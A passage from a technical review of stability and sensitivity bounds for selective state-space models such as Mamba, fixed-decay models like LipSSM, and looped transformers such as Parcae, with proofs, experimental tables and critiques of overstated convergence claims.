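- ρ limits the change in the timescale. At every step, τₜ and τ′ₜ differ by at most a factor of e^ρ.
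- η is the largest difference between the targets cₜ and c′ₜ.
- M is a limit on the absolute value of c′ₜ.

The gap between the two states then never exceeds

E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

The proof first limits the change in the kept fraction q. The function 1 − e^(−y) starts at 0 and rises ever more slowly, so increasing y by 1% increases the function by at most 1%. Applied to y = aτₜ, this gives

|qₜ − q′ₜ| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)(1 − qₜ).

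A small relative change in the timescale thus changes q by at most a small fraction of 1 − q, the weight on the target. Next, write eₜ for hₜ − h′ₜ and subtract one update from the other:

eₜ = qₜeₜ₋₁ + (1 − qₜ)(cₜ − c′ₜ) + (qₜ − q′ₜ)(h′ₜ₋₁ − c′ₜ).

The three terms come from the old gap, the change in the target and the change in the timescale. In the last term, h′ₜ₋₁ and c′ₜ both lie between −M and M, so they are at most 2M apart. Inserting the limits gives

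|eₜ| ≤ qₜ|eₜ₋₁| + (1 − qₜ)E.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old gap and E. Since the gap starts at 0, it can never exceed E.

For M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.01, E is 2(e^0.01 − 1), or about 0.020. If a disturbance changes every timescale by at most 1% and leaves the targets unchanged, it moves the state by at most about 1% of its range from −1 to 1, however many steps the cell runs.

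The bound needs no lower limit on the timescale because a cell that forgets slowly also takes in new errors slowly. If 1 − q is 0.0001, a step removes only 0.01% of the old gap, but it adds at most 0.01% of E. The usual bound Lₓδ/(1 − λ) does not account for this because it combines the largest error that any step can add with the slowest decay at any step. Generic interval arithmetic has the same weakness. In one model that Humphries and Midgley trained, it gave a range for the state about 95 times as wide as the range from the averaging argument.

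Now suppose we know only that the timescale changes by at most d. A step can then change q by about ad, even if 1 − q is much smaller. For example, with a = 1, a timescale of 0.0001 and a change of 0.01, q changes by almost 100 times 1 − q. Each step may add an error of up to about 2Mad, so the bound on the gap after L steps is η + 2MadL. If the timescale is always at least τ_min, the bound stops growing at about η + 2Md/τ_min, which is still very large if τ_min is tiny.

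A tighter proof could not eliminate the early growth of this additive bound, because a limit on the difference alone allows one run to have a timescale near 0 and stand still while the other has a timescale of d and keeps moving towards its target. Softplus rules this out because, if the disturbance changes z by at most ζ, the timescale changes by at most a factor of e^ζ, so one can set ρ = ζ. The absolute change in the timescale can come close to ζ only where the timescale is large, but the additive bound uses the largest change even where the timescale is tiny.

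### How close the cell bound is

To see how large the gap can get, suppose the target alternates between M and −M, with tiny timescales. The undisturbed run's timescale is larger by a factor of e^ρ whenever the target is M, and the disturbed run's is larger by the same factor whenever the target is −M. The undisturbed state then settles slightly above 0 and the disturbed state slightly below, and the gap approaches 2M·tanh(ρ/2). For M = 1 and ρ = 0.01 this is 0.010, half the proved bound.

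Humphries and Midgley also searched for worse cases by gradient ascent, starting from 64 random sequences and from sequences shaped like this example. They found no larger gap, though they have not proved that none exists. For small disturbances, the theorem therefore overstates the worst case by a factor of at most about 2. For large disturbances, where ρ exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), the theorem adds nothing because E is above the limit of 2M + η that follows from the range of the states alone.

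The code released with Mamba uses a slightly different update, which multiplies the target by aτ/(1 − e^(−aτ)). This factor grows with the timescale, so the bound requires an upper limit on the timescale but still no lower limit. If G is the largest value of the factor, the bound becomes Gη + 3GM(e^ρ − 1). With aτ at most 1, G is 1.58, and the bound in the numerical example rises from 0.020 to 0.048. Neither version of the bound covers Mamba-3, whose complex-valued state update is not a weighted average.

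### One day of order-book data

An order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell a security. Humphries and Midgley used about 4.55 million rows of order-book records from 28 January 2021 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. They trained two small models to read 100 consecutive updates and predict the price change over the next 100. Each model has two Mamba blocks of 2,048 cells. One model bounds the timescale between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other computes it with softplus. The bounded model learned some predictive signal, since its predictions on later data from the same day had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the actual price changes.

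The theorem covers one cell, which is only part of a block. The block normalises its input, mixes each step with the three before it, computes the timescales and targets, runs the cells, reads out their states, multiplies the result by a gate and applies a final matrix. Humphries and Midgley followed a disturbance through all these stages to obtain a certificate that limits the change in the block's output per unit of change in its normalised input, with both changes measured by their largest coordinate. The certificate holds for every input sequence of any length, whereas verifiers that unroll a network certify one length at a time.

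The table compares this certificate with one that uses the additive bound in each cell. The last column uses the smallest timescale that Humphries and Midgley could prove for each channel.

| Model and block | Log-timescale bound, any length | Additive bound, 5,000 steps | Additive bound with smallest timescale, any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, first | 9.3 million | 5.0 billion | 216 million |
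| Bounded, second | 6.1 million | 3.3 billion | 137 million |
| Softplus, first | 18.5 million | 359 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Softplus, second | 14.6 million | 287 billion | 4 × 10²² |

In the bounded model, the additive bound is tighter for at most the first eight steps. In the softplus model, it is looser at every length, and the smallest timescale helps little because it is only about 10⁻²¹ for some channels.

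The new certificates are far tighter than the additive ones on a long stream, but still much too loose to be useful. With a certificate of 9.3 million, an input change of one millionth could move the output by about 9. Multiplying the certificates of the bounded model's two blocks gives more than 10¹³, even without the normalisation between them. The normalisation's sensitivity was at most 3.9 on the inputs in the data, but a certificate that covers every input has to use at least 653.

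### Where the slack arises

To estimate the true sensitivity, Humphries and Midgley attacked each block with gradient ascent on windows of 10 to 5,000 steps. For input changes of one millionth, the attacks found sensitivities of at most about 60, and the certificates were about 300,000 to 3 million times as large. The sensitivity found by the attacks rose by a factor of 1.4 to 7.3 from the shortest windows to the longest, partly because the search has more positions to try in a longer window. Over the same range, the additive bound without a smallest timescale rose by a factor of at least 445.

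Humphries and Midgley also compared the certified change after each stage with the largest change they produced there by randomly disturbing the block's input. The table shows the ratios for the first block of the bounded model.

| After this stage | Certified change divided by largest change found |
|---|---|
| Input to the cells | 8.2 |
| Coefficients that scale this input | 134 |
| Targets | 537 |
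| States | 15,400 |
| Readout | 324,000 |
| Gate and final matrix | 46.5 million |

Random disturbances rarely come close to the worst case, so the true slack is smaller, and the last ratio exceeds those from the attacks for the same reason. Still, the ratios show that the slack comes from more than one stage. The gate and final matrix add the largest factor, about 140. The cells add a factor of 29, of which the theorem's looseness explains only a factor of about 2.

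The bound is loose mostly because the calculation gives every intermediate quantity an interval that covers all possible inputs, then assumes the worst value in each interval. But these quantities all depend on the same input, and no single input can make them all take their worst values at once. The product of spectral norms overestimates a feed-forward network's sensitivity for a similar reason.

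A bound computed around a known input avoids most of this because it uses, for example, the actual distance between each cell's state and its target instead of 2M. For input changes of up to 0.0001, this local bound was at most 12.7 times the sensitivity that the attacks found. Leaving out the log-timescale theorem changed the local bound by at most 0.034%. The theorem makes little difference here because, when the timescale is known, an absolute limit on its change can be converted into a relative one, so the two ways of measuring agree for small changes.

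The guarantee available before deployment is therefore valid but very loose. The local bound is much closer to the measured sensitivity, but it covers only small changes to one input sequence, so on a live stream a developer would have to keep recomputing it as data arrive.

Rounding weakens the guarantee further, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. When the input changes by one millionth, 32-bit rounding errors in the bounded model can exceed the certified change in about half of the cells. In one 16-bit format, q rounds to exactly 1 in the slowest cells, so those cells no longer compute a weighted average and the theorem does not apply.

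### Is Mamba more sensitive than a transformer?

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with GPT-2 Small, a transformer of similar size. They measured how strongly small changes to hidden activations affect the output scores, and estimated the largest Lipschitz constant. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

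| Measure | Mamba | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient sensitivity | 75.7 ± 54.0 | 17.6 ± 7.8 |
| Largest Lipschitz constant | 3,523 ± 6,964 | 251 ± 176 |

Mohan and colleagues write that Mamba's Lipschitz constant is 25.71 times GPT-2's, but their averages give a ratio of 14.0. The ratio for gradient sensitivity is 4.3. The standard deviation of Mamba's Lipschitz constant is about twice its average, so a few very large values probably dominate that average.

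Higher sensitivity in Mamba would be consistent with a stable recurrence. Contraction limits how long errors in the state persist, but the matrices and gates around the recurrence can still amplify a disturbance within a single step. The comparison covers only one model of each kind, trained on different text, so it doesn't show that the architecture causes any difference. Halloran and colleagues found Mamba and Pythia about equally sensitive to lower precision, but they measured changes in test accuracy, which can stay the same while the output scores change considerably.

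### Gain bounds for models with fixed decay

If the state-space matrices don't depend on the input, one can build a gain bound into the model before training, as in a REN. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) does this for a stack of layers, each a linear state-space model followed by a slope-restricted activation.

The simplest method is to limit the gain of each layer and multiply the limits, but this can be much too strict. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, while the next layer does the opposite. Each has a gain of 2, so the product of the gains is 4, even though the two layers together leave the signal unchanged. LipSSM avoids this by passing a weighted norm from layer to layer. If the norm between the two layers weights the first coordinate by 1/2 and the second by 2, each layer has a gain of 1, and the product is also 1. Training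 adjusts these norms along with the network's weights.

Within each layer, LipSSM needs a matrix with spectral norm at most 1. It gets one from the formula

(I + K + Y)⁻¹(I − K − Y),

where K is any skew-symmetric matrix and Y is any symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. For a single number, K is 0 and the formula gives (1 − Y)/(1 + Y), which lies between −1 and 1 for every Y ≥ 0. Rescaling by the layer's norms then turns this matrix into the layer's weights. Like a REN's gain bound, the guarantee does not cover errors in the starting state, which must be zero in every layer.

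To check the bound, Yoshino and colleagues set it to 1 and searched over weights and inputs for the most sensitive network. In all 16 combinations of depth and state size, they found sensitivities between 0.996 and 1. Some LipSSM networks therefore nearly reach the bound, but a trained network may be well below it.

They then trained LipSSM to imitate the system sₜ = αsₜ₋₁ + uₜ with output tanh(sₜ), whose gain is 1/(1 − α). They compared it with LipKernel, a convolutional network that also has a built-in bound but uses only a fixed number of recent inputs. Every network had a bound of 10. The table gives normalised squared errors, with LipKernel's taken from the best of three window sizes.

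| α | Gain of the system | LipSSM: sensitivity found | LipSSM: error | LipKernel: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0005 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.0006 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.0031 | 0.43 |

LipSSM was far more accurate than LipKernel, but it took about 100 minutes to train, compared with 10. Its longer memory can't explain the whole difference in accuracy. At α = 0.1, an input three steps old contributes only a thousandth of its original size, so LipKernel's windows were long enough, but its error was still high. The experiment didn't include an unconstrained state-space model, so it doesn't show how much the bound reduced accuracy.

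*L2RU* (Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) also lets the developer choose a gain bound in advance. Its "L₂-bound" limits the size of the whole output sequence relative to that of the input sequence. Such a bound generally does little to limit the difference between two runs. For example, the function u·sin(1000u) is never larger in magnitude than its input, but near u = 1 it can magnify a small change about a thousandfold. L2RU combines gains of linear systems with Lipschitz constants of nonlinear functions, so it should limit differences too.

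Their original formulas give a dense state matrix, which is slow to simulate and hard to initialise well. A follow-up on control, *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026), uses a complex diagonal matrix instead. Training can then start with eigenvalue magnitudes as close to 1 as the developer wants, which gives the model a long memory.

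None of these constructions covers Mamba, because they keep the state matrix fixed. Giving up selectivity can hurt performance. Halloran and colleagues note that S4-type models, which have fixed matrices, did worse than transformers of similar size on language. The lack of a suitable bound for Mamba also affects control. Cevaal and colleagues' Mamba-based controller worked well in experiments, but they explain that proving stability would require a Lipschitz bound for the network, and they outline only how one might derive a local bound.

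### Penalising instability during training

Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, keep Mamba's selectivity and add a stability penalty to the training loss. The penalty encourages passivity, a property from control theory that treats the state as a store of energy. In a passive system, the stored energy never rises by more than the input supplies. If V(h) = ½hᵀPh is the energy for some fixed matrix P, u the input and y the output, the condition for one step is

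V(h₊) − V(h) ≤ uᵀy − β‖h‖²,

where β ≥ 0 sets how much energy must be lost. This holds for all states and inputs exactly when a certain matrix, computed from the update at that step, has no positive eigenvalue. The penalty is the largest positive eigenvalue, averaged over the steps.

They tested it in SST, a forecasting model that combines a Mamba branch with an attention branch, on seven datasets at four forecast horizons each. They also corrupted the test inputs with noise, spikes, missing blocks, changes in amplitude or a repeated last value. In the table, the violation is the average of the eigenvalue that the penalty targets, and forecast error is mean squared error.

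| Test inputs | Training | Violation | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Without penalty | 0.0358 | 0.38580 |
| Clean | With penalty | 0.0029 | 0.38582 |
| Corrupted | Without penalty | 0.0235 | 0.70808 |
| Corrupted | With penalty | 0.0051 | 0.70809 |

On clean inputs, the penalty reduced the average violation by 92% with almost no effect on the forecasts. On corrupted inputs, the reduction was 78% based on the averages, although the paper's text gives about 60%. The state also stayed slightly smaller, but the forecasts were no better, and corruption still nearly doubled the error.

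One reason is that passivity does not limit sensitivity. A layer that multiplies its input by 1,000 is passive, because uᵀy is never negative, but it has a gain of 1,000. The penalty also did not remove every violation, and the largest eigenvalue on clean data fell only from 2.60 to 1.90.

Zubić and Scaramuzza suggest that the rest of the network absorbs much of the corruption's effect, so improving the Mamba recurrence barely changes the forecast. In a related experiment, SST gave the Mamba branch an average weight of only about 0.31. Stability may also be unable to correct these corruptions. If the recorded amplitude is wrong, a forecaster that follows its input closely will forecast wrongly, however stable its recurrence is.

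## Looped transformers: when only part of the update is constrained

A looped transformer passes its input through the same block of layers several times, instead of once through a stack of different layers as an ordinary transformer does. This adds computation without adding weights. Each output of the block becomes its next input, so the model is a recurrent network that runs over steps of computation instead of over the text. The hidden state h holds one vector for every token, and each loop revises all of them while the text stays the same. If the update contracts, the state therefore settles at the same resting point wherever it starts, and further loops don't change it.

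### Parcae

Looped transformers are difficult to train because the state can grow with every loop. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, address this by splitting the update into a linear part and a remainder:

h₊ = Āh + f(h, e).

Ordinary layers compute e from the text before the loop starts, and other layers turn the final state into predictions. The diagonal matrix Ā sets the fraction of each coordinate that carries over from one loop to the next. The function f contains the rest of the update, including attention and a term that feeds in e. Each diagonal entry of Ā has the form exp(−Δ·exp(a)), where a and the positive number Δ are learned, so the entry always lies between 0 and 1, like the decay in Mamba. Earlier designs either fixed Ā at the identity or left it unrestricted.

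Prairie and colleagues trained looped models at five learning rates, from 0.0002 to 0.001. An unconstrained model trained successfully only at the lowest rate. Normalising its state in every loop let it train at rates up to 0.0004, while Parcae, which constrains Ā, trained at all five. The unconstrained runs that failed had learned an Ā with a spectral radius of at least 1. Parcae includes other changes, but when the researchers added the changes one at a time, a 140-million-parameter model failed to train until they constrained Ā.

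With 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae scored 28.44 on Core, a collection of language benchmarks. A standard transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, scored 25.45. But looping takes extra computation. When Prairie and colleagues held computation fixed, looping raised a 140-million-parameter model's score from 15.0 to 16.2 at the largest budget, but lowered it from 11.8 to 10.5 at an eighth of that budget. The best number of loops grew as computation to the power 0.40, and the best amount of training text to the power 0.78, so ten times the computation calls for about 2.5 times the loops and six times the text.

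### Why a bounded Ā is not enough

Prairie and colleagues derive their stability condition by dropping f, which leaves a linear system. With f included, the states of two copies of the network with the same input can move apart. If no entry of Ā exceeds ρ and f has Lipschitz constant L in the state, one loop multiplies the gap between them by at most ρ + L, so the update is certain to contract if ρ + L is below 1. With ρ = 0.36 and L = 1, the bound is 1.36, which does not rule out growth.

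One-unit loops show what can happen when the sum is larger. In

h₊ = 0.36h + tanh(h),

copies that start at 0.1 and −0.1 settle at 1.37 and −1.37. The loop h₊ = 0.36h − 2 tanh(h) ends up jumping between 1.25 and −1.25 forever. Like adding up sizes in a REN, the condition ignores signs, so a loop such as h₊ = 0.36h − 0.9 tanh(h) can fail it and still contract.

If f never exceeds B in length, a bound on Ā keeps the state bounded, eventually within about B/(1 − ρ). Transformer blocks usually meet this condition because they normalise their inputs, rescaling each token's vector to a standard size. The constraint can therefore prevent exploding states during training without making the loop a contraction.

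### Claims of guaranteed convergence

*RD-ViT* (He, 2026) uses a looped transformer to outline heart structures in medical scans and claims "guaranteed convergence". The paper first states that ρ < 1 is sufficient for contraction, which is false for the full update. It later gives the correct condition, ρ + L < 1. It reports ρ ≈ 0.36, so L would have to be below about 0.64, but it never measures L. A standard transformer block adds its input to its output. If the block in *RD-ViT* does this, the linear part alone multiplies the state by about 1.36.

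The model was trained with eight loops, and its accuracy stayed the same with 10, 12 and 16. This is weak evidence of convergence, because the model has a halting mechanism that freezes each patch of the image once a learned score passes a threshold. By the end of training, patches used only 1.4 effective loops on average. Extra loops may therefore change little because most patches have already stopped updating.

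Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Looped World Models*, apply Parcae's update to a model that predicts how an environment responds to a series of actions. They call its state transitions "provably stable" for predictions of any length, again because of the bound on Ā. Elsewhere they make the narrower claim that the linear component contracts. Even if the state stays bounded, prediction errors can grow within those bounds, as in a chaotic tanh network. Between actions, the state also passes through layers outside the loop, which Ā does not constrain.

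Other papers state a condition on the whole update. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) scales the state by α, adds the scaled input and then applies the block. The contraction factor is therefore α times the block's Lipschitz constant, so with α = 0.36, the loop contracts if that constant is below about 2.8. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) also requires the whole loop to contract, calls this "non-trivial" to ensure, and uses a training penalty to encourage it.

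### Measuring the whole update

Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, measured both parts of the update in small networks modelled on Parcae. The networks had random weights, 16 tokens and 32 coordinates per token, with the same entry ρ throughout Ā. Buehlmaier ran each one for up to 20,000 loops and, if it settled, computed the Jacobian of the full update at the resting state.

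Eigenvalues are a valid test here, unlike in a tanh network with changing inputs, because the Jacobian stays the same from loop to loop once the state reaches a fixed point. If the spectral radius is below 1, small differences between states eventually fade, even if the spectral norm, which bounds growth over a single loop, is above 1.

In the table, L is the local Lipschitz constant of f at the resting state of one network. The last two columns cover ten sets of random weights, and the spectral radius is averaged only over the networks that settled.

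| ρ | L | ρ + L | Spectral radius | Networks that did not settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.93 | 0.841 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1.23 | 1.73 | 0.896 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.53 | 0.947 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 1.14 | 0.974 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.12 | 1.07 | 0.988 | 2 of 10 |

The sum is above 1 in every row. The norm of the full Jacobian was also above 1 in every network that settled, averaging 1.88 at ρ = 0.3 and 1.07 at ρ = 0.9. A small error can therefore grow for a few loops before it fades. In the networks that did not settle, the state stayed bounded but kept changing, even though Ā met Parcae's constraint.

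Changing ρ does not bring ρ + L below 1, because L changes with it. At rest, h = ρh + f, so the state is f/(1 − ρ), which grows as ρ approaches 1. Normalisation makes f depend on the relative sizes of the coordinates, not their overall scale, so a given change in the state affects f less when the state is large. As a result, L is roughly 2.5(1 − ρ) in these networks, and the sum is about 1 + 1.5(1 − ρ). By this formula, L would be about 1.6 at He's ρ of 0.36, far above the limit of 0.64, though He's network may behave differently.

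A larger ρ also makes the loop settle more slowly, even if only one coordinate is slow. When Buehlmaier raised a single entry of Ā from 0.5 to 0.99 and left the other 31 at 0.5, the number of loops needed to settle rose from 168 to 1,535. At ρ = 0.9, each doubling of the network's width shrank the gap between the spectral radius and 1 by about a third, and 29% of the widest networks, with 256 coordinates per token, did not settle.

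*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that many trained looped language models settle into a state that repeats after each full pass through the loop. Each layer in the loop may settle into a different state, so the model goes through the same cycle of states on every pass.

### Supplying the question at every loop

A loop that contracts everywhere needs to receive its input repeatedly. If the input only sets the starting state, the loop converges to the same state for every question, and the model eventually gives the same answer to all of them. For example, h₊ = 0.5h converges to 0 from any starting value, while h₊ = 0.5h + e, which adds the input e at each step, converges to 2e.

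*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) extends this argument to loops that do not contract everywhere. If the loop receives the question only at the start, then for almost all weights its resting states are isolated points that do not depend on the question. The question can only determine which of them the loop reaches. Near a stable resting state, the gradient with respect to the question also vanishes as the number of loops grows, as it does for a neuron that stores a bit.

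Supplying the input at every loop, which Labovich calls recall, lets the resting state h* vary smoothly with the input. If J is the Jacobian of the update with respect to the state and G the Jacobian with respect to the input, both taken at rest, then

dh*/de = (I − J)⁻¹G,

provided that J has a spectral radius below 1. For h₊ = 0.5h + e this gives 2, as expected.

Labovich trained one-layer looped transformers on running parity, sudoku and chess puzzles, using up to 30 loops in training and 500 in testing. No network without recall solved any of the 512-bit parity problems after training on 32 bits. On chess and sudoku, networks without recall sometimes succeeded, but the best network with recall always did better on the harder test problems.

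The next table shows five sudoku networks with recall. Before the block runs, each network multiplies the old state by a trained matrix W and adds the input. This sum either replaces the state or only determines the change to it. Some networks also normalise the state after each part of the block. Labovich checked convergence on five puzzles per network and measured accuracy on a separate set of hard puzzles.

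| State normalised | Role of the mixture | Learning rate | Spectral radius of W | Spectral radius of full update | Puzzles on which it settled | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Replaces state | 0.001 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 16.2% |
| Yes | Determines change | 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 2 of 5 | 37.1% |
| No | Replaces state | 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 5 of 5 | 21.0% |
| No | Replaces state | 0.003 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 4 of 5 | 0.0% |
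| No | Determines change | 0.001 | 1.13 | – | 0 of 5 | 1.6% |

The first network settled even though W has a spectral radius of 1.61, so a bounded linear part isn't necessary for convergence either. Its stability came from normalisation. When Labovich recalculated the spectral radius of the full update at the same resting states without normalisation, it rose from 0.96 to 5.59.

Settling did not guarantee correct answers. The most accurate network settled on only two of its five puzzles, while another settled on four and solved no hard puzzles. Although five puzzles are too few for a precise comparison, the results fit Labovich's view that stability is necessary for reliable looping but not sufficient for good answers.

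### Running more loops than in training

Running extra loops could let a model spend more computation on harder problems. Labovich's parity results show that this can work. Each token could attend to only a few neighbours, so information needed more than a hundred loops to cross a 512-bit sequence. The best networks with recall solved nearly all of these problems, although training never used more than 30 loops.

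In Parcae, the benefit of extra loops levelled off near the average number used in training. With only the constraint on Ā, the 140-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.97 after eight loops but 8.99 after one. When Prairie and colleagues drew a separate number of loops for each training sequence, the one-loop loss fell to 3.38 and the eight-loop loss barely changed.

Buehlmaier found a case in which running extra loops made a network lose the correct answer. The task was to copy a symbol to a later position, with attention restricted so that the symbol moved one position per loop. After training with exactly eight loops, the network was always correct at eight, 89% correct at nine and 42% correct at ten. From twelve loops on, it did no better than chance. Training had made the network more stable, lowering the spectral radius at the resting state from 0.84 to about 0.72. However, the network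 produced the answer before it reached the resting state and no longer gave it once there. When Buehlmaier varied the number of loops between 7 and 16 during training, the network worked throughout that range but not far beyond it.

Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues (2026), in *Rotate the Loop*, attribute part of the limit on extra loops to the diagonal form of Ā. If two of its diagonal entries are 0.9 and 0.5, the corresponding coordinates of a stored vector, equal at the start, differ by a factor of 357 after ten loops. Normalisation can restore the vector's length but not its direction, so different stored vectors become hard to tell apart. Zemtsov and colleagues instead divide the coordinates into two groups. Within each group, Ā shrinks all coordinates by the same factor and rotates them in pairs, which preserves the angles between stored vectors. The norm of Ā stays below 1, as in Parcae.

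They trained language models with both forms of Ā. The table gives perplexities for the smallest, with 60 million parameters.

| Loops | Diagonal Ā | Rotating Ā |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.10 | 28.40 |
| 8 | 22.45 | 19.08 |
| 16 | 22.45 | 18.82 |
| 48 | 22.45 | 18.62 |

Most of the advantage appears by eight loops, and the next forty lower the rotating model's perplexity by only 2.4%. In a harder memory test, the network had to track a sequence of 128 permutations of five objects. After training with up to 32 loops, the diagonal version gave the correct final arrangement 69% of the time at 32 loops and 77% at 48, while the rotating version reached 89% and 93%. A version with the same two groups but no rotation reached 81% at 32 loops, so much of the gain came from equal shrinkage within each group.

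### Changed inputs

None of these experiments tests whether a stable loop makes the outputs less sensitive to changes in the input. Buehlmaier disturbed the state while keeping the input fixed. In an extreme case, with the state and input scaled down to nearly zero, a small disturbance grew up to 147-fold over eight loops, but every disturbed run still returned to its original resting state.

A changed input moves the resting state. Because recall supplies e at every loop, any change in e acts as a constant disturbance. If J has an eigenvalue of 0.96, such a disturbance in the corresponding direction builds up to 25 times its size. The layers that compute e and those that read the final state can amplify the change further, and the constraint on Ā doesn't cover either set of layers.

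A suitable test would be to repeat the REN aircraft-vibration experiments with a looped transformer, but this would first require bounding f and the layers outside the loop.
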